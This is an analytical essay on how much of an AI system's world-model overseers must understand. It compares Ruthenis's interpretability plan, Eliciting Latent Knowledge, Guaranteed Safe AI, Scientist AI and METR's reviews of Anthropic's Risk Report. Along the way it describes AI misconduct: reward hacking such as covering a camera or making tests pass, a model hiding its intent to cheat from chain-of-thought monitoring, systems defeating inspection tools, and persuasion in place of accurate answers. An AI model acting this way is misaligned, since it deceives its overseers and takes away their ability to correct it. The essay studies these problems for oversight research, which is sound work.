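The double-standard argument concerns single decisions. A driver who learns that night driving raised his premium can challenge the price or change his habits. He has learned almost nothing about how the system would handle a different question, but this hardly matters if the system only prices car insurance. The human standard applies to a whole world-model, which a system might use to answer questions about medicine, engineering and politics. Someone overseeing that system needs a description that also covers questions nobody has asked yet, and the reasons for past answers may not provide one.

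The human standard treats people and machines alike, since it requires no more understanding of an AI system than we have of ourselves. Hill's objection therefore applies to it. We know very little of what our colleagues believe, and fill in the rest by assuming that they are much like us. Few people, for example, have ever asked a colleague whether she knows that children feel pain. An overseer with equally large gaps in their understanding of an AI system would be less justified in assuming that it is like us, so the same amount of understanding would leave them less safe.

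How much less we can assume about an AI than about a person depends on how closely its world-model resembles ours. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, a good world-model will use many of the same concepts as people do, and some of our assumptions about people will carry over to AI. AlphaZero is partly encouraging because it shares many chess concepts with people, but it also has some of its own.

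Ruthenis's original plan avoids part of the problem, because a world-model without goals cannot decide to make paper clips. But it also can't adjust itself to fit a wrong description, as Peters's recruiter does, so its readers have to find the mistake themselves.

In a later article, *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) argues that people can reasonably trust AI-based science without full transparency, because even science done entirely by humans draws conclusions from limited evidence and may turn out to be wrong. That seems right for predictions that scientists can check in a laboratory, such as the strength of a new alloy. The argument is less reassuring for a method of uploading a mind, since the first full test would have to use a real person's mind.

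## What the standard would catch and what it would miss

*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, a January 2023 post by Ruthenis, argued that being able to read only an AI system's world-model would be enough for alignment, which means getting the system to reliably pursue what people want. The tools Ruthenis imagined would show people everything an advanced AI system knows and let them add or remove concepts, while the system's goals and plans stayed hidden.

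### From a readable model to a safe system

In training, developers can only reward what they can measure, but people mostly care about things that are hard to measure. A cleaning robot that earns a reward whenever its camera shows no dirt may learn to cover the camera. If developers could read the robot's world-model, they could find its concept of a clean room and reward the robot when that concept applied, whatever the camera showed.

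Ruthenis described several ways to use such a concept. Developers could retrain the existing system to aim at it. They could also keep only the world-model and train a new decision-making part on top, which would not inherit any goals the old system had picked up. If researchers understood planning well enough, they could write a program by hand to search the world-model for a good course of action, which would give them the most control. If all of this failed, people could study the world-model directly for ideas that might solve the rest of the problem. The world-model would then stay as capable as it was when they extracted it. This last option is close to the plan Ruthenis announced in 2025.

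Developers would still have to choose what to aim at. Ruthenis doubted that "human values" refers to anything definite, because people are too inconsistent and confused about what they value. Better targets might be corrigibility (a system's readiness to accept correction) or the concept of what someone meant by an instruction.

The post also explains why the world-model should be easier to read than the goals. Every part of the system that plans or reacts has to look things up in the world-model, so Ruthenis expected it to store its concepts in a consistent format. Anyone who worked out the format could then read all of the world-model. Ruthenis saw no similar reason for a system's habits and goals to share a format.

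Ruthenis admitted that the evidence for a single store of knowledge was mixed. Researchers had edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model talked about the tower as if it were there, but didn't mention it when asked about Rome. A system that kept all its facts about Rome in one place would be expected to mention it. Ruthenis suspected that researchers had failed to find the unified world-model, or that the systems of the time were not capable enough to need one. Until we know whether systems have a unified world-model, an overseer who has read one account of Rome in a system can't assume that the system never uses another.

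### The locksmith and the burglar

One reader objected that the post leaves out motives, since two agents with the same concepts but different purposes will behave very differently. A locksmith and a burglar may know exactly the same things about locks, so someone who could read only that knowledge could not tell which of them was the burglar.

Ruthenis replied that the post claims people could use a readable world-model to build an agent with goals they had chosen. It does not claim that a shared understanding of the world leads to shared goals. Someone can know what a paper clip is, for example, without wanting to fill the universe with paper clips.

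This reply works for the plans that discard the old agent, but less well for retraining the existing system. Developers would have to check that retraining had changed the system's goals and not just its behaviour during tests, which they couldn't do by reading the world-model. So even on Ruthenis's argument, an AI system that people can read is not yet safe, though it gives developers a good part from which to build a safe one.

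The argument also assumes that the world-model can be read perfectly, while the human standard requires much less. The difference matters most for the concepts developers would want to use as targets. Another reader was very optimistic about finding a concept like "chair" in an AI system's world-model, but very pessimistic about finding human values there. A third pointed out that a world-model may contain several concepts that roughly match a human one, and that training affects which ones it contains.

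Suppose developers find a concept that seems to mean "honest" and matches their own judgement in every case they try. It might instead mean "what an inspector would call honest". The two concepts agree as long as inspectors make no mistakes. But an agent trained to pursue the second would have a reason to look for cases where inspectors can be fooled, so the misreading could matter a great deal when the concept is used as a goal, even if it hardly matters when the concept is only used to describe things.

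A world-model could reveal a system's motives in one way. If the system models itself, its world-model would include some description of its own goals, which people could read. Ruthenis advised against relying on this, because a system with an accurate picture of itself might also be clever enough to defeat the tools used to read it. A less capable system's picture of itself might be wrong. Claude, for example, said it had added 36 and 59 the way schoolchildren do, but it had used a different method.

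### When there is no agent

The objection about motives has less force against the plan in *Research Agenda*, because a world-model with no agent attached has no motives to hide. The main danger is then that the model is wrong. If it predicts that a drug is harmless when it damages the liver, people who trust the prediction will get hurt. Reading the model is a good way to catch this kind of mistake, since a pharmacologist could see that it leaves out how the liver breaks down the drug.

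But the model could still contain agents. A commenter on the agenda argued that people and other agents shape so much of the world that nobody can predict it well without modelling them. An accurate model of a clever agent might include the agent's suspicion that it is in a simulation and its attempts to influence whoever is running the simulation.

Ruthenis agreed that this was one of the main ways the plan could fail, and suggested keeping agents out of the data, since a model of biology and physics might be enough to find treatments that raise intelligence or a way to upload minds. Ruthenis also wants the model to work with summaries instead of simulating everything in detail, much as a mathematician writes sin *x* instead of adding up its infinite series. Most agents would then appear only as rough approximations. The commenter answered that traces of agents are in nearly all our observations,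 perhaps even those of basic physics, and that removing them could make the model very unreliable.

Ruthenis seems to have the stronger argument for questions in chemistry, and the commenter for questions about an economy or a war. In either case, Ruthenis would like people to inspect the finished model for dangerous agents before anyone runs it, which would take a far more thorough inspection than the human standard requires. According to *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, the arguments for readability apply mainly to stored concepts, and are less certain to apply to the scenarios a system plays out using them. Human self-understanding has a similar limit. Someone can list what she knows about a friend, but when she imagines telling him bad news, she can't say what produces the reply she imagines.

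A modelled agent might be harmless if the model confined it well enough. Ruthenis gives the example of an agent in a box whose only output is a small screen, which displays a mathematical proof after a separate program has checked it. If the box works as designed, the people outside get a valid proof or nothing, whatever the agent wants. Nobody has to understand the agent, but this only works for questions whose answers a program can check.

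Goals could also arise from training. Besides modeling the world, a system that answers questions has to find the relevant part of its model and put it into words people understand. In 2023 Ruthenis worried that this might take general intelligence, and that a system trained to do it could end up trying to convince people of its answers instead of translating them. Human raters have already rewarded persuasive wrong answers, at least when neither they nor the model they were rating could easily find the right one.

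Finally, an inspector who approves a world-model can't also approve whatever someone later connects to it, such as an agent. Another commenter noted that developers had quickly combined earlier language-modelling breakthroughs with reinforcement learning to make agents. Ruthenis proposed sharing the dangerous parts of the research only with people who understand the risk and can keep a secret. The commenter replied that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have said something similar.

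### Ten harmful dependencies

Even without an agent, how much of a world-model people understand can be a poor guide to how much of the danger they have found. Suppose a world-model has ten harmful dependencies, which are things it relies on that would eventually lead to a disastrous answer. If overseers correctly understand 70% of the model and the dependencies are spread evenly through it, they find seven and miss three.

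Now suppose developers have spent years favouring models that pass inspection, and eight of the ten dependencies lie in the part nobody can read. The overseers still understand 70% of the model, but they find only two of the dependencies. The testable version of the human standard measures coverage and accuracy, so it could give both models the same score.

How harmful dependencies end up in the part of a model that inspectors can't read depends on what developers do when a model fails inspection. In an example with 1,000 models, half have one harmful dependency, half have none, and inspectors can again read 70% of each.

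| What developers do with the 350 models that fail | Models that pass in the end | Of these, models with a harmful dependency |
|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 650 | 150 (23%) |
| Retrain them, which removes half the dependencies and hides the other half | 1,000 | 325 (33%) |
| Retrain them, which hides every dependency | 1,000 | 500 (50%) |

Discarding the models that fail inspection cuts the share of harmful models from 50% to 23%. But the inspectors can't see any of the remaining dependencies, so a second inspection with the same tools would find nothing and add no reassurance. Retraining can be much worse. In the last row, it removes none of the danger and leaves every model looking clean.

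In 2025, OpenAI researchers reported a case similar to the last two rows. A model they were training sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem, and it often wrote in its chain of thought that it was going to cheat. When they penalised it for such thoughts, it learned to hide its intention and kept cheating. A chain of thought is not a world-model, and hiding something in writing may be easier than hiding it in the activations. Still, developers create the same pressure whenever they train a model until it passes an inspection.

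Developers can reduce the pressure by keeping some inspection tools out of training and using them only for a final check. This helps less if they keep retraining until a model passes, because the check then affects which model they keep, even if it never directly changes the network's weights.

Human self-opacity has a different history. A cyclist can't say how she balances because she makes too many adjustments, too quickly, to notice them all. Nobody has bred people by inspecting their brains and rejecting the visibly harmful ones, so what people can't report about themselves is likely to be mostly ordinary, with no special concentration of bad intentions.

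The biologist Robert Trivers proposed a partial exception. He thought people evolved to deceive themselves because someone who believes his own lie is better at deceiving others. If he was right, natural selection favoured hiding some motives from other people. But other people could inspect only faces and behaviour, and the process took thousands of generations. It would also have left people with broadly similar blind spots, whereas, on Hill's argument, different AI systems may hide quite different things.

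### Other things an overseer could be asked to understand

Paul Christiano, who founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, proposed the much stricter requirement that the overseer should know whatever the system knows when it acts. If a system recommends a route because it has worked out that a bridge is about to collapse, the overseer must be able to find that out too. Christiano did not expect one person to manage this alone, so the overseer could be a team of people with many AI assistants, provided the team could trust them.

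This requirement rises with the system's abilities, since a system that knows more needs an overseer who knows more. It is also more lenient than the human standard in one way, because the overseer has to know that the bridge will collapse but not how the system represents bridges.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, sets out the main difficulty. It describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief might steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system may know that the diamond is gone, but the people watching still see a diamond. They want to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that answers questions about what the system knows.

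People can train the reporter on cases where they know the right answer. But two different reporters would do equally well on those cases: one that looks up the answer in the system's world-model, and one that outputs what a person watching the camera would believe. Their answers differ only when people are fooled, which is when people need the reporter and can't supply the correct answer for training. The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals for solving this problem in a competition in early 2022 and paid $274,000 in prizes, but none of the proposals was a complete solution.

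Ruthenis thought that reading the world-model would solve this problem. It would if people could read the model perfectly, because they could find the concept of the diamond and see whether the model still represented one in the vault. But people who understood the model only as well as the human standard requires might make the same mistake as the bad reporter, for the same reason. They might take a concept to mean the diamond because it fits in every ordinary case, when it actually stands for what the camera shows.

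*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes a way to verify an AI system's safety without understanding the system itself, which can be an opaque neural network. This requires a world-model that people can audit, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the safety statement according to the world-model.

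For example, an AI system might control an insulin pump. The world-model would describe how insulin and food affect blood sugar, and the safety statement might require the chance of a dangerously low level to be less than one in a million. If the verifier proved that the system stayed within this limit, nobody would need to know how it chose each dose. But if the world-model left out alcohol, which can also lower blood sugar, the proof would give no assurance for a patient who drank. The proposal therefore depends on people who read the world-model noticing what is missing from it, which is also the hardest part of measuring coverage.

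The insulin pump is a favourable case because physiologists already have good models of blood sugar, but nobody has an auditable model of how a persuasive chatbot affects an election. In 2024 the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began funding work on this approach through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple set up. The 2024 paper offers a plan for such guarantees, with more results for narrow engineering problems than for general-purpose AI.

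Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, signed that paper and then proposed a system of a different kind. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and has no goals in it. One part of the system generates theories to account for the data. A second part answers questions by working out how likely each answer is, given those theories. It should take all plausible theories into account instead of betting on one:

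P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory)

Σ means the system adds up the results for all the theories. Suppose one theory is 95% likely to be right and implies a 0.1% chance of harm from some action, while a rival theory is 5% likely to be right and implies a 30% chance. The total is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.3, or about 1.6%. If the limit were 1%, the system would block the action, even though the action is almost harmless under the more likely theory. Bengio and colleagues want to use the system this way to check the actions of other AI agents.

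People could read the theories if the system states them clearly. Nobody can calculate the probabilities by adding up every possible theory, so they would come from a neural network, which may be as opaque as any other. Bengio and colleagues want to train the network so that it scores best when its probabilities are correct, and so that more computing power brings it closer to them. In effect, they ask people to understand the theories and to trust the inference for its reliability without following each calculation, as hospitals trust a nurse whose hunches have a good record.

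That division of work seems sensible, but it is weakest for rare and dangerous actions, because the network has hardly any record of them. In June 2025 Bengio launched a nonprofit called LawZero to develop the idea, with about $30 million in initial funding. The original paper gives a design and reasons to expect it to work, but does not report a finished system.

The table shows how the requirements differ.

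| Standard | What people must understand | What may stay opaque |
|---|---|---|
| The human standard | As much of the world-model as people understand of their own | The rest of the world-model, and any goals or plans |
| Christiano's requirement | Whatever the system knows when it acts | How the system represents it or found it out |
| Guaranteed safe AI | A world-model and a statement of what is safe | The system that the proof is about |
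| Scientist AI | The theories it uses | The network that works out the probabilities |

The human standard is probably the easiest of these to meet, partly because it doesn't specify which facts matter. Someone could meet it by understanding a great deal about the vault and nothing about the diamond. The other three start with a question the overseer needs answered, such as whether an action is safe, and determine what somebody has to know to answer it. Scientist AI is the closest to Ruthenis's plan, since both rely on a body of knowledge without goals, but Ruthenis wants people to be able to read all of it.

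### When the models are too weak to do much harm

The case that existing systems are safe rests largely on something other than understanding them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that there is a low risk of a catastrophe caused by misalignment in the company's models, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the report also covers two other dangers, automated AI research and chemical and biological weapons.

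Anthropic is careful to state how confident it is in its claims. It considers it very unlikely that its models have severe, unnoticed misalignment across most situations. If they did, it thinks its precautions would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It also lists ways its assessment could be wrong. For example, the models may be better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes, or may realise more often that they are being tested.

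METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the dangers of AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

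The reviewers worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication, but it redacted nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes in response to its comments and did not alter their conclusions.

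Their review shows that when understanding is incomplete, a judgement of low risk can depend on a model's limited ability to do harm. Such a model is fairly safe whatever is in the parts nobody has interpreted. The review does not test the human standard, because Anthropic did not claim to understand its models' world-models as well as the standard requires.

That kind of safety runs out as models improve, and it may be hard to tell when. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already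 crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

A standard of understanding would have to become stricter to make up for this. In the simplest case, harmful dependencies are spread evenly through the model and each is as likely as before to cause trouble. The expected damage is then proportional to the share of the model that overseers don't understand, multiplied by the damage one missed dependency can do. Suppose overseers understand 70% of a model, and a missed dependency in its successor could do ten times as much damage. To keep the expected damage the same, they would have to understand 97% of the successor, which cuts the share they don't understand from 30% to 3%. If a missed dependency could do a hundred times as much damage, they would need to understand 99.7%. Even these figures would be too low if training had pushed the harmful dependencies into the part overseers don't understand.

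The human standard depends on how well people understand themselves, so it doesn't become stricter as machines become more capable. It may be strict enough for a system that prices homes, where a missed dependency costs somebody money and an appeal can correct the error. For a system that could cause a catastrophe, the required coverage has to depend on how much damage a mistake could do.
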